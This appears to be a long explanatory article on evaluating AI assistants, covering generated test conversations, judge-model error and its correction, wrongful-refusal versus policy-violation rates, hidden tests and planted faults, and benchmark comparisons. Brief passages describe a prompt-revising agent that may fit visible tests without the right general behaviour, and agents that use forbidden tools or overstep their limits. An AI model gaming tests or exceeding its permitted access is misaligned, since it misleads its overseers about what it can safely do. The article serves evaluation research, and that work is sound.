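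TurnFlow's scenarios list what the final reply must and must not contain, because testers can't prepare a reference answer to a question that nobody has written yet. A language model looks for evidence of each item, and ordinary code applies the rules for passing.

To write its conversations, *ComplexIF* (2026) has a language model plan all the user's turns in advance, then rewrite each one to respond to what the assistant said while keeping the original request and every requirement. Its tests then give every model the finished conversation and score only the model's last reply. But a tester could rewrite the turns this way during a live test. For example, if a planned question referred to "this curler" and the assistant had failed to name him, the rewritten question would name him.

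### Generated tests for ordinary software

Scenarios for ordinary software are also hard to turn into runnable tests. The AI agents in *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* got 77 of 171 scenarios to run. They wrote connecting code for another 42 in which at least one step passed.

The agents could explore the program, run their code, read the error messages and try again, up to four attempts. The strongest alternative, a single prompt, had only one attempt, so some of the agents' advantage may come from having more chances. The agents also cost about 10 cents per scenario, compared with half a cent for the single prompt.

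A pass doesn't prove that the new code tests the right behaviour, because every scenario came from software that already passed it, and code that left out the important checks could pass too. The researchers therefore compared the new code with the original programmers' version. In the 135 scenarios where the new code ran far enough to compare, it reproduced a median of 35% of the original method calls. The missing calls don't necessarily make the tests wrong, since different code can check the same behaviour.

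Generated conversations are easier to run because a chatbot accepts any text. But for the same reason, a wrong reference answer produces no error message, as in the Budd conversation.

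## Scoring the results, and checking the scorer and the suite

After an assistant answers the questions in a test suite, testers have to decide which answers are right. They can give each answer or trace to a judge model, or write code that checks particular facts about the run. Both methods make mistakes, and a judge's mistakes can change a failure rate by many percentage points. Testers can measure the judge's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with people's. They can also check the suite by breaking the assistant on purpose and seeing whether any test fails.

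### Judge models and fixed checks

Bhagat and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge every system except those built on GPT-4o, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges. A fully correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a reply with the right departure time but the wrong arrival time scores 0. In ASSERT, Microsoft's tool, the judge reads the whole trace and returns a verdict with a reason, the permitted or forbidden behaviour it based the verdict on, and the turn or action responsible, so a developer who doubts the verdict can check that point in the trace.

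Fixed checks, or assertions, are ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same trace. They work well for Rehan's agents, which record their decisions in separate fields. But code that reads only the decision field can miss a contradiction, such as an agent recording a refusal there but promising the passenger a refund in its message.

For the airline assistant, testers might divide the work like this:

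| Behaviour | Scorer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking before answering a refund question | Code that reads the trace | Fails a sensible route the tester didn't expect |
| Never calls a forbidden tool | Code that reads the trace | Misses the fault if no test tempts the assistant to call it |
| Gives the right landing time | Code if the reply has a time field, otherwise a judge | The reference answer is wrong |
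| Explains a baggage rule without misleading the passenger | Judge | The judge misreads the rule or is too strict |

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Code checks the final records, the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the details submitted match those the customer confirmed. A judge checks the wording for problems such as misleading promises. In one example, two agents file identical disputes about a bank payment, but only one gives the customer a legally required notice.

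Across seven models, 69% of the 840 runs reached the right outcome, but 80% of those broke at least one process rule, so only 14% of all runs passed both kinds of check. The process score is strict, since a single failed item, however minor, fails the run. Still, a test that checked only the final records would have accepted every run with the right outcome.

Tests with a simulated user need one more check, because the simulated user can cause a failure. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that work with images and phone apps. Code checks whether each run changed the apps' data as the task required. One judge then assesses the assistant, and another assesses whether the simulated user behaved coherently.

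### Wrongful refusals and policy violations

Microsoft's example run of ASSERT tested a travel-planning agent on five scenarios. The agent wrongly refused in two (40%) and violated a policy in three (60%). Five scenarios are far too few to estimate how often either failure happens, but they show why testers should report the two separately.

The usual fixes for policy violations and wrongful refusals work against each other. A developer who sees policy violations will probably make the agent's instructions stricter, which can lead to more wrongful refusals. Suppose an airline's refund assistant receives 100 requests it should grant and 100 it should refuse. It gets half of them wrong whether it grants everything or refuses everything, so the airline could not tell from a combined failure rate of 50% whether it risked losing money on improper refunds or losing customers over wrongful refusals.

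The two rates also need different denominators. Only a request that the assistant should grant can lead to a wrongful refusal, so testers should divide the wrongful refusals by the number of such requests. ASSERT's example divides both counts by the same five scenarios. If a suite contained 90 requests to grant and 10 to refuse, an assistant that granted all 100 would have a violation rate of 10% by that method, even though it granted every request it should have refused.

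### How well judges agree with people

Bhagat and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human scores on their generated conversations. The correlation was 0.50 on celebrity trivia and 0.54 on sports trivia for GPT-4o, and 0.61 and 0.70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call this strong reliability and note that the correlations are statistically significant, but significance only shows that the judges did better than chance.

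Suppose people and the judge each mark 40 of the same 100 answers as wrong. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge would catch 28 of the 40 real failures and wrongly flag 12 of the 60 correct answers. At 0.7, it would catch about 33 and wrongly flag about 7. That may be good enough to find weak areas, but it leaves a lot of room for error in a specification's failure rate.

Both judges had higher correlations on HybriDialogue, the human-written benchmark, at 0.76 and 0.78. Generated conversations may be harder to judge because their questions are more indirect and more of their reference answers are wrong. Bhagat and colleagues also list questions with several valid answers as a cause of failure, so the judge may have failed some correct answers that differed from the reference answer.

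A judge can also be too strict and still correlate well with human marks. On four celebrity specifications, one GPT-4o system's failure rate averaged 55% when the judge marked it and 32% when people did. The paper doesn't make clear whether they marked the same conversations, so the judge's strictness may not explain the whole difference. But if the true failure rate was 32%, a judge that caught every failure and also flagged a third of the correct answers would report about 55%, and its correlation with the human marks would still be about 0.63.

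Microsoft reports agreement instead of correlation for ASSERT's judges. Across more than ten types of behaviour, the judges typically agreed with people on 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with one another on about 90%. Microsoft adds that judge models differ in strictness and in how they treat borderline cases.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret when violations are rare. If one run in ten contains a violation, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

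*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a formal check of whether the information an agent retrieved supported its answers. The judge and the check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09, because both rejected most answers and would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

The strongest recent models can be poor judges too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to look for policy violations. On a sample of 30 runs from one benchmark, the committee's verdicts matched the human labels on 24, and it found one of the five violations that people had found. A judge that passed every run would have matched the human labels on 25. The sample is small, and the two human annotators initially disagreed on three runs.

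The judge in *PROBE* (2026) had the opposite fault and flagged too many cases. Two people checked 208 cases for policy violations and disagreed on only one. They found violations in 20% of the 207 cases they agreed on, while the judge found them in 77%. The judge missed only four real violations but wrongly flagged 121 cases, nearly three-quarters of the acceptable ones.

Judges do much better with specific questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) broke each phone task into individual criteria, and its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.89. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which looks for programming agents that overstep their limits, judges agreed well with people on narrow points such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking everything it did over a long log.

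Human labels can help improve a judge as well as measure it. In Yu and colleagues' study, a software-engineering expert labelled 120 traces and compared the labels with GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts to refine the judge. Testers who do this should measure agreement on other traces, because a judge will probably look better on those used to refine it.

A judge can also detect a fault without the team learning of it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic gate meant to catch failures flagged none. Many of the defects involved several turns, for example when a customer said "confirm my order" and the agent had lost track of which order she meant.

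In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. But its scoring form only had categories for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under tone of voice. The gate didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A better judge would have made no difference until the company changed the form and connected it to the gate.

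Teams can look for some of a judge's blind spots without human labels. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a good trace, for example by changing a tool's name, removing a required input, or altering a tool's result. A reliable judge should prefer the original. This tests whether the judge reads the tool calls, although real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

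Suppose an assistant really gets 20% of its answers wrong, and the judge scoring it catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. In 1,000 answers, the judge will catch 180 of the 200 failures and flag 80 of the 800 correct answers, so the measured failure rate will be 26%.

If f is the true failure rate, c is the share of failures the judge catches, and a is the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate m is:

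> m = c × f + a × (1 − f)

Solving this for f gives the correction:

> f = (m − a) / (c − a) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent formula for accuracy, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With these error rates, the judge overstates the failure rate when it is below 50% and understates it when it is above. It would report a true failure rate of 80% as 74%, and a perfect assistant would appear to fail 10% of the time. Both airline assistants that Bhagat and colleagues tested had a measured failure rate of exactly 10% on questions about baggage policy. If a judge with these error rates had scored them, that result would be consistent with no failures.

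To use the correction, a team needs to estimate c and a from answers marked by people. Suppose people mark 50 answers as correct and 50 as wrong, and the judge's error rates on these answers match those in the example. If the judge has also scored 700 test answers, the corrected failure rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of human marks, so running more tests would hardly reduce it.

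Marking 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones would reduce the margin to about 8.4 points. The false-alarm rate matters more here because most of the assistant's answers are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The correction becomes unstable when c and a are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. In the example, the difference is 0.8, so an error of one point in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by 1.25 points. For the judge in *PROBE*, the difference was only about 0.17, so the same error would change the corrected rate by almost six points. No correction is possible for the coffee company's gate because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the formula does not work for a gate that never reports a defect.

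Comparing two assistants is riskier, because the judge may treat them differently. Suppose both really fail 20% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those failures, but it also wrongly flags 10% of one assistant's correct answers and 20% of the other's, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. Their measured failure rates would be 26% and 34%. If the team corrected both using the judge's error rates on the first assistant, it would get 20% and 30%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 10.

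Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in practice when comparing two small language models on biology questions. For one judge, c − a was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for both.

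Wrong reference answers distort failure rates in a similar way. Before the human check, about 81% of the celebrity trivia assistant's reference answers were correct. Suppose a perfect judge strictly follows the reference answers, and every answer compared with a wrong reference fails. A true failure rate of 20% would appear as 35%, because the 19% of questions with wrong references would all fail, along with 20% of the rest.

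Correcting for the judge's errors removes this distortion only if the people who check the judge consult the documents. If they also rely on the stored answers, they will repeat the judge's mistake, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. Wrong stored answers can also make an assistant look better if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote them.

### When one model writes the tests and takes them

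GPT-4o wrote the test specifications, conversations and reference answers that Bhagat and colleagues used, and some of the systems they tested also ran on GPT-4o. Those systems might have an advantage, either because they interpret GPT-4o's wording more easily or because they make the same mistakes as the reference answers.

To check, they compared systems built on GPT-4o with otherwise identical systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that failure rates differed by an average of 1.8 points for celebrity trivia, 1.9 for sports trivia and 0.06 for the airline assistant, and conclude that the overlap had little effect.

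The two models differ more on individual scenarios than these small figures suggest. The figures match the result of averaging each model's published failure rates and then subtracting, which lets differences in opposite directions cancel out. On compensation for delayed flights, the GPT-4o airline assistant failed 40% of the time and the Claude one 55%. On questions about an aircraft whose model name was missing, GPT-4o failed 70% of the time and Claude 59.5%. Across the seven generated airline scenarios, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.4 percentage points, about 90 times the reported figure.

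Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the GPT-4o systems and GPT-4o scored the Claude systems, so neither model judged its own answers. But if one judge was stricter than the other, that could create a gap between the systems or hide one.

Even if both assistants failed equally often in every scenario and a single perfect judge scored them, the test could still favour one of them, because the two models may differ in ability. Suppose the Claude assistant would fail 50% of the time on neutral questions and the GPT-4o assistant 60%. If the GPT-4o assistant failed ten percentage points less often on GPT-4o's questions, both would fail 50% of the time and the test would appear fair.

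A better experiment would run both assistants on two suites, one written by each model, and use the same independent judge throughout. Suppose the assistants tied on GPT-4o's suite, but the Claude assistant scored 15 points higher on Claude's. A difference in ability alone should give the Claude assistant a similar lead on both suites, so this result would suggest that at least one suite favoured its author. The experiment could not show which one, but adding a suite written by people would help.

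### Hidden tests and planted faults in TDAD

A suite with an accurate scorer may still pass a broken system. In Rehan's method, TDAD, one AI agent writes tests and another revises a new agent's prompt until the new agent passes them. The revising agent might satisfy those particular tests without producing the right behaviour in general, so Rehan uses three further checks.

One is to hold back 30–60% of the tests. TestSmith, the agent that writes them, usually makes the basic test for each path in the decision tree visible and hides the reworded and altered versions. PromptSmith, the agent that revises the prompt, runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause, and makes a small change to fix the largest group. It has up to six rounds to pass every visible test. The hidden tests are in separate storage that PromptSmith can't open, and they run only after it has finished.

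Another check, mutation testing, involves breaking a system on purpose to see whether the suite's tests fail. A third agent, MutationSmith, receives the finished prompt and a list of faults, such as skipping identity checks or revealing private data on request. For each fault, it rewrites the prompt to introduce the fault as a careless developer might. A separate test then checks whether the tested agent's behaviour has changed. If this check fails five times, Rehan leaves the fault out. The mutation score is the share of the remaining faults that make at least one visible test fail.

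The last check gives each specification a second version with two or three related changes, such as a new tool and stricter rules. For example, an agent that approves expenses must now get a manager's approval for amounts above a limit. PromptSmith starts from the first version's prompt and sees only the new visible tests. Tests from the first version then check whether the agent has kept the behaviours that were not supposed to change.

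Rehan tried this with four agents, running both versions of each three times, for 24 runs in all. TDAD succeeded when the prompt passed every visible test:

| Agent | Successful runs, version 1 | Successful runs, version 2 | Hidden tests passed, version 1 | Hidden tests passed, version 2 | Mutation score, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 97.6% | 62.5% | 100% |
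| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 96.6% | 88.3% | 94.4% |
| Computer incidents | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
| All | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 97.3% | 77.7% | 95.9% |

The hidden pass rates and mutation scores cover only the successful runs. Five of the twelve attempts at a second version failed, so 77.7% describes only the agents that TDAD finished and is not an estimate of what a team should expect at the start. The failed attempts with usable logs still passed about 95–98% of their visible tests.

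The results for the second versions show why hidden tests are useful. One customer-support agent passed every visible test but only 51% of the hidden ones. PromptSmith may have fitted the prompt too closely to the visible tests, or some of the hidden tests may have been wrong. Rehan doesn't say which. The finished second versions still passed 97% of the tests of older behaviour, so most of the problems were with the new requirements.

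Hidden tests can't reveal a misreading of the specification if the visible tests are based on the same misreading. TestSmith writes both sets from the same specification. If it misread "within 24 hours of booking" as "by the end of the next day", an assistant that followed the wrong rule could pass every test in both sets. Rehan also used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every role, which makes shared misreadings more likely.

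The mutation scores look excellent, at 86–100% for the first versions and 100% for all the second ones, but the tests missed two faults. In one of three runs, the tests for the data-analysis agent did not detect that it was inventing numbers. In both successful runs for the computer-incident agent, the tests did not detect that it had stopped looking up the official instructions.

However, TestSmith, which writes the tests, could apparently see the list of planted faults. Rehan includes the list in the specification file as failure modes that the test suite must detect. TestSmith receives this file, and Rehan doesn't mention removing the list first. He does keep MutationSmith from seeing the tests, but TestSmith could still write tests for the listed faults. The scores may therefore measure how well a suite detects faults that were listed in advance, which is easier than detecting unexpected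 ones.

Rehan also left out the roughly 13% of planned faults that never produced the intended change in behaviour, which could raise the scores. Some of these prompts may have been naturally resistant to the fault, but as he acknowledges, others may have been real blind spots. In a fairer experiment, someone who hadn't seen the tests would choose the faults and keep them secret from the test writer. Yadav's suite of 30 ordinary scenarios for an airline agent detected none of seven planted defects, which suggests how different the result could be.

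### Faults outside the prompt

TDAD plants faults only in the prompt, but a compound system can break in many other places. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes changing the prompt, the tools, the model or the context the model receives, one at a time. For the airline assistant, testers could give the retriever an outdated baggage policy or make the flight database return the wrong time zone.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in the connections between agents and tools across ten multi-agent systems. The faults include removing a handover between agents, making a tool return errors, and letting an agent use a forbidden tool. One of the ten is a sample customer-service system from OpenAI, in which one agent sends each request to a specialist, another answers common questions, and a third changes passengers' seats.

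They compared several suites that imitate common ways of testing. One resembles the quick tests a developer might write, and covers the agents closest to the start of the conversation and their tools. Another has one or two tests for each agent, like a benchmark that checks whether tasks succeed. They ran each relevant test three times on the original system and three times on the faulty one, and counted a fault as detected if at least two of the faulty runs differed from the original's usual behaviour.

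The developer-style suite detected 72% of the faults that changed which tools or agents the system used, and the task-based suite detected 56%. Both did worse when a fault allowed an agent to use a forbidden tool, detecting 56% and 50% of those faults. If the agent that answers common questions gains permission to change seats, it will still answer those questions correctly. A tester is likely to notice the fault only by asking that agent to change a seat.

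A suite with a test for every connection and every restriction detected all the faults, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that this was by design, because they used its results to decide which faults counted as detectable. The other suites' scores may also be too high, because the experiment counted any consistent change in behaviour as detection, while in ordinary use a test has to identify the new behaviour as wrong. For example, a judge that reads only the final answer could easily pass a run in which an agent used a forbidden tool.

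This is a particular concern for the airline suite that Bhagat and colleagues' method generated, because none of the seven published scenarios requires the assistant to refuse anything. The suite would probably miss a fault that let the assistant do something forbidden. Bhagat and colleagues did not plant faults to test this.

Their suite would also be poor at detecting new faults where the assistant already does badly. The assistant failed 78.6% of the time-zone questions, so only about 15 of the usual 70 could change from right to wrong if a developer broke the conversion completely. A team that wants to use such a suite to catch future mistakes also needs some easier questions that the assistant answers correctly as long as the system works.

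## What the comparison with fixed benchmarks found

Bhagat and colleagues report that their method revealed "failure rates twice as high as human-curated datasets", but that figure compares individual scenarios with averages over whole benchmarks. In their fairer comparison, people marked answers to questions about the same documents, and the generated questions produced failure rates 44% higher than one benchmark and 37% higher than the other. The results are useful mainly as a guide to where each assistant fails.

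### The assistants and the benchmarks

The celebrity trivia assistant had three retrieval designs. Dense-RAG, the simplest, searches once and answers from the five closest 300-word chunks. In Self-RAG, the language model decides whether to search and checks its own work. In ReAct-RAG, it alternates between reasoning and searching, so it can search again after reading the first results. The sports assistant searches text and tables separately. One version finds tables by similarity in meaning, and another uses MURRE, which searches for them in several steps. The airline assistant had only one design.

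All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Current models would probably have lower failure rates. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with them, though recent studies of similar systems are relevant to parts of it.

The celebrity assistant's pages come from QuAC, one of the two human-written benchmarks. The crowd workers who asked its questions saw only a section's title and the article's opening paragraph, and a partner who could read the section answered with excerpts from it (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018). Each conversation stays within one section of about 400 words. The questions average six or seven words, and a fifth of them have no answer in the section.

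The sports assistant's benchmark is easier by design. In *HybriDialogue*, Nakamura, Levy and colleagues (2022) started from complicated questions that required both text and tables. They thought real people might not ask such questions, so they had crowd workers break each one into a conversation of four to six simpler turns. They also restricted what a worker could ask about next, partly to "moderate the difficulty of questions". Bhagat and colleagues' prompt does nearly the reverse by requiring a final question that draws on every document.

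The third baseline, MT-CQA, consists of conversations that a language model writes turn by turn, using the method of Lee and colleagues. It helps show whether machine-written questions in general would be equally hard.

### Single scenarios against whole benchmarks

With GPT-4o and the simplest retrieval, the celebrity assistant failed 24.6% of QuAC's questions. Its failure rate was 2.6 times as high, at 63.2%, on the generated scenario about a celebrity's influence on politics. The sports assistant failed 26.1% of HybriDialogue's questions. Its failure rate was 2.7 times as high, at 71.6%, on the generated scenario about the significance of a sports award.

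However, the 71.6% sports figure is for the version with MURRE, while the 26.1% figure is for the version without it. Without MURRE, the assistant failed 60.3% of the award questions, or 2.3 times the benchmark average.

A single scenario is also a poor comparison for a benchmark's average, because any benchmark contains some groups of questions that are much harder than the rest. Using all the generated scenarios with published results is fairer. With the simplest retrieval, the nine celebrity trivia scenarios have failure rates from 50.0% to 67.1%, with an average of 59.5%, so even the lowest is slightly more than twice QuAC's average. The ten sports scenarios range from 34.3% to 60.3%. Their average of 45.4% is 1.7 times HybriDialogue's, and only three of the ten have rates more than twice HybriDialogue's average.

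Even these averages may be too high, because Bhagat and colleagues say they published the additional scenarios to highlight failures. The airline assistant had no benchmark to compare with, so its results neither support nor weaken the claim.

### The same documents, marked by people

For the fairer comparison, Bhagat and colleagues took four specifications for each trivia assistant and collected the Wikipedia pages that matched them. They kept only the benchmark questions about those pages, and used both MT-CQA and their own method to generate conversations from the same pages. People then marked the answers from GPT-4o, which used ReAct-RAG for celebrity trivia and the simplest retrieval method for sports trivia.

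| Assistant | Subject | Human-written benchmark | MT-CQA | Bhagat and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Early life and education | 40.1% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| | Influence on politics | 15.1% | 10.1% | 35.0% |
| | Sports achievements | 8.8% | 9.8% | 24.4% |
| | Music and society | 25.2% | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| | All four | 22.3% | 14.1% | 32.2% |
| Sports | Sports records | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
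| | Sports awards | 20.4% | 12.9% | 52.8% |
| | Famous venues | 34.2% | 13.0% | 45.8% |
| | National teams | 36.1% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| | All four | 32.2% | 16.4% | 44.0% |

The generated questions were harder overall, but their failure rate was at least double the benchmark's in only three of the eight groups: politics, sports achievements, and awards. The human-written questions were harder in two groups, by nearly six points for early life and education and by less than two for national teams. With about 70 questions in a group, the national teams gap could easily be chance.

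The claim of doubling does hold against MT-CQA. Bhagat and colleagues' questions produced 2.3 times its failure rate for celebrities and 2.7 times for sports. So a language model doesn't automatically write hard questions, and the researchers' prompt and choice of documents probably explain the higher failure rates.

The MT-CQA results also show how sensitive such comparisons are to the test setup. In the whole-benchmark comparison, MT-CQA had failure rates of 31.4% and 27.4%, slightly higher than those of the human-written benchmarks. On the shared documents, its rates were about half to two-thirds of those of the human-written benchmarks. The documents, the scorer and the celebrity assistant's retrieval design had all changed between the two comparisons, and together these changes reversed the order.

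The choice of scorer may explain much of the original gap. On the four celebrity scenarios, the judge's average was about 55% and the human average was about 32%, though people may not have scored the same conversations as the judge. On the closest four sports scenarios, the averages were about 52% and 44%.

But the human-written benchmarks show no similar drop. QuAC's failure rate was 24.6% over the whole benchmark and 22.3% when people marked the shared documents, while HybriDialogue's rose from 26.1% to 32.2%. We would expect this if the judge was too strict mainly with generated conversations, on which it also agreed less well with people, and if so, the judge's errors account for part of the doubling.

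### Harder tests and better tests

Even a correctly measured failure rate doesn't show that one test is better than another. Anyone can get a 100% failure rate by asking unanswerable questions and marking every reply wrong. The prompt for the generated conversations specifies indirect wording, and about a fifth of the celebrity reference answers were wrong before the human check. Both can raise the failure rate without revealing a fault that a developer should fix.

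Some of the failures were on questions with several right answers, which Bhagat and colleagues call "Multi-Correct". One asks about musicians active for five decades whose work reflects a sense of social justice. Bob Dylan and Joan Baez would both fit, but an assistant that picks one could fail if the reference answer names the other.

A few airline questions have a similar fault. One asks for the departure location of "a flight scheduled on January 7, 2025", without saying which flight. Bhagat and colleagues recorded the failure as a wrong choice of tool, but the best response would be to ask for the flight number. This question belongs to the multi-city trip scenario, whose 78.0% failure rate may therefore partly reflect unclear questions.

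People make these mistakes too. Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page for the airline part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, that 24 of the 50 tasks have faults. In some, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Princeton HAL offers a cleaned version with the other 26 tasks. The human-written benchmarks that Bhagat and colleagues used also have some wrong reference answers, so the failure rates measured on them are probably too high as well, though by less.

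*RAG-TESTER* more recently compared how many failures different tests find. Its software aims questions at difficult passages, neglected parts of a document, and information the document doesn't contain. Across 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, these questions produced 6.6% more failures than questions from a simpler generator. They produced about 25% more failures with OpenAI's models. With open-weight models they produced 3% fewer, mainly because one weak model failed the simpler questions even more often.

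The researchers then checked 382 of the flagged failures from both sets of tests, mostly by having four larger models vote on them. They found that 74, or 19%, were false alarms. We don't know whether one set had more false alarms than the other, so we can't tell how much of the 6.6% is real faults.

### Where the airline assistant failed

Bhagat and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, which is that the method is meant to locate failures. A developer may not care whether the overall rate is 45% or 55%, but needs to know which situations to work on. The airline assistant shows this best. Its results include three specifications that people wrote, although the software still wrote the conversations for them:

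| Scenario | Specification written by | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage policy | Model | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Invalid ticket number | People | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Compensation for a delay | Model | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Payment by invoice | People | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| Cancelling a flight | People | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Last-minute travel changes | Model | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| Aircraft with no model name | Model | 70.0% | 59.5% |
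| Hotels near the airport | Model | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| Multi-city trip | Model | 78.0% | 73.8% |
| Flight times across time zones | Model | 78.6% | 78.5% |

The first five scenarios mostly need the right policy, while the last five need the databases and often several tools in the right order. With both models, each of the last five had a higher failure rate than any of the first five, which an overall average would not have shown.

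The recorded errors also help the developer work out what to fix. When a passenger asked about luxury hotels in a city with a Gothic cathedral, the assistant answered from the model's general knowledge instead of the hotel database. When another asked which aircraft had flown to Melbourne, it called no tool. On cancellations, it sometimes looked up the wrong policy. Stricter instructions about using tools might fix the first two errors, while the third suggests a problem with the policy retriever.

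The scenarios that people wrote had a lower average failure rate with GPT-4o than the model's did, at 34.8% against 59.9%. Some of this gap may come from the subjects rather than from who wrote the scenarios. People wrote about tickets, cancellations and payments, which policies largely cover, and the model's two policy scenarios averaged only 25%. For the sports assistant, where the subjects were more alike, three human-written scenarios averaged 35.6% and the model's ten averaged 45.4%. The human-written scenario about basketball records had a failure rate of 24.3%, slightly below the average for HybriDialogue.

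### What the trivia scenarios revealed

Results by scenario can also show whether a change to a system helps. Adding MURRE raised the failure rate from 34.3% to 62.5% on questions about leagues that had expanded, but lowered it from 39.4% to 22.5% on questions about major tournaments. Across all ten generated sports scenarios, the average failure rate rose from 45.4% to 48.3%, so a developer looking only at the average would probably conclude that MURRE did little. A developer who saw the results by scenario might keep MURRE for some questions and turn it off for others.

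The same is true of the celebrity assistant's retrieval designs. With GPT-4o, Self-RAG had the highest average failure rate, at 66.8%, compared with 59.5% for the simplest design and 58.2% for ReAct-RAG. On questions comparing two sports stars, Self-RAG failed 72.0% of the time and ReAct-RAG 46.2%. But Self-RAG did best on questions about artists' influence on architecture.

Fixed benchmarks can also show where a system fails if someone sorts their questions by subject. On the shared celebrity pages, the failure rate on QuAC's questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.1% across subjects, a wider range than on the generated questions. But the two kinds of test can rank subjects differently. Awards were the easiest of the four sports subjects in HybriDialogue and the hardest in the generated conversations. A developer using HybriDialogue would work on sports records first, while one using the generated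 tests would start with awards. Which choice would help users more depends on what users ask about awards.

### Types of failure

To find out why answers were wrong, Bhagat and colleagues sorted the sports assistant's failures on 300 questions into three types:

| Type of failure | Generated questions | HybriDialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to retrieve from several documents | 44 | 11 |
| Failure to work out what a word or phrase refers to | 39 | 27 |
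| Failure to find or use a fact | 87 | 43 |
| Total | 170 | 81 |

They write that their method found errors at least twice as often as the benchmark. That is true of the total and of two of the types, but not of coreference errors, which are failures to work out what a word or phrase refers to. Their method found 39 of these, only 44% more than the benchmark's 27. Coreference errors made up 33% of the benchmark's total and 23% of the total from the generated questions.

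The biggest difference was in retrieval from several documents, partly because of how the two sets of questions were made. HybriDialogue's conversations mostly stay on one page and the passages linked from its tables, so they give the assistant few chances to fail at combining documents. Bhagat and colleagues built each of their questions from a chain of documents. Their tests therefore check for a weakness that the benchmark mostly doesn't cover, which is useful if real users also ask questions that span several documents. The category for finding or using facts is too broad to help much, because it also includes questions with several right answers, where the assistant may have done nothing wrong.

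Failure rates rose with the number of documents behind a question, and they were also higher in conversation. To measure the effect of conversation, Bhagat and colleagues rewrote questions by hand so that each made sense on its own. The celebrity assistant failed 59.4% of the original questions and 52.3% of the rewritten ones. The sports assistant failed 43.7% and 39.6%. In relative terms, the share of right answers was about 15% lower in conversation for the celebrity assistant and 7% lower for the sports assistant.

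A much larger study found similar effects with newer models. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that require several linked facts and had a simulated user reveal each question one clue at a time. They tested ten language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven retrieval methods, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the reference answer. On average, scores were 11.7% lower in conversation than when the system received the full question at once. In one dataset, scores for full questions also fell as the number of linked facts rose, from 40.0 with two to 31.6 with three and 20.0 with four.

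That 11.7% loss occurred when the retriever received all the user's messages. When it received only the latest one, the loss was 16.3%, presumably because a message that mentions only "that film" gives a retriever little to search for. The retriever that scored best on full questions had the largest loss in conversation. Handa and Azad also found cases in which the retriever had found the evidence over several turns but the language model failed to combine it.

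Fixed benchmarks have begun to test for these weaknesses too. *MTRAG-UN* (2026) contains 666 tasks from conversations in six domains, including banking and telecommunications. It concentrates on questions that make no sense without the earlier conversation, have no answer, or leave out necessary details. Current systems still struggle with them. Bhagat and colleagues compared their method with benchmarks from 2018 and 2022, so its advantage over a newer benchmark like *MTRAG-UN* could be smaller.

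Some of the loss in conversation is fairly easy to repair. When Handa and Azad had the simulated user repeat the earlier clues, the gap nearly disappeared for a group of retrievers that prepare their queries in a similar way. A developer whose assistant keeps failing on phrases such as "this curler" could add the user's earlier messages to each search, then rerun the same scenarios to see which improve.

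## How closely generated questions and simulated users match real ones

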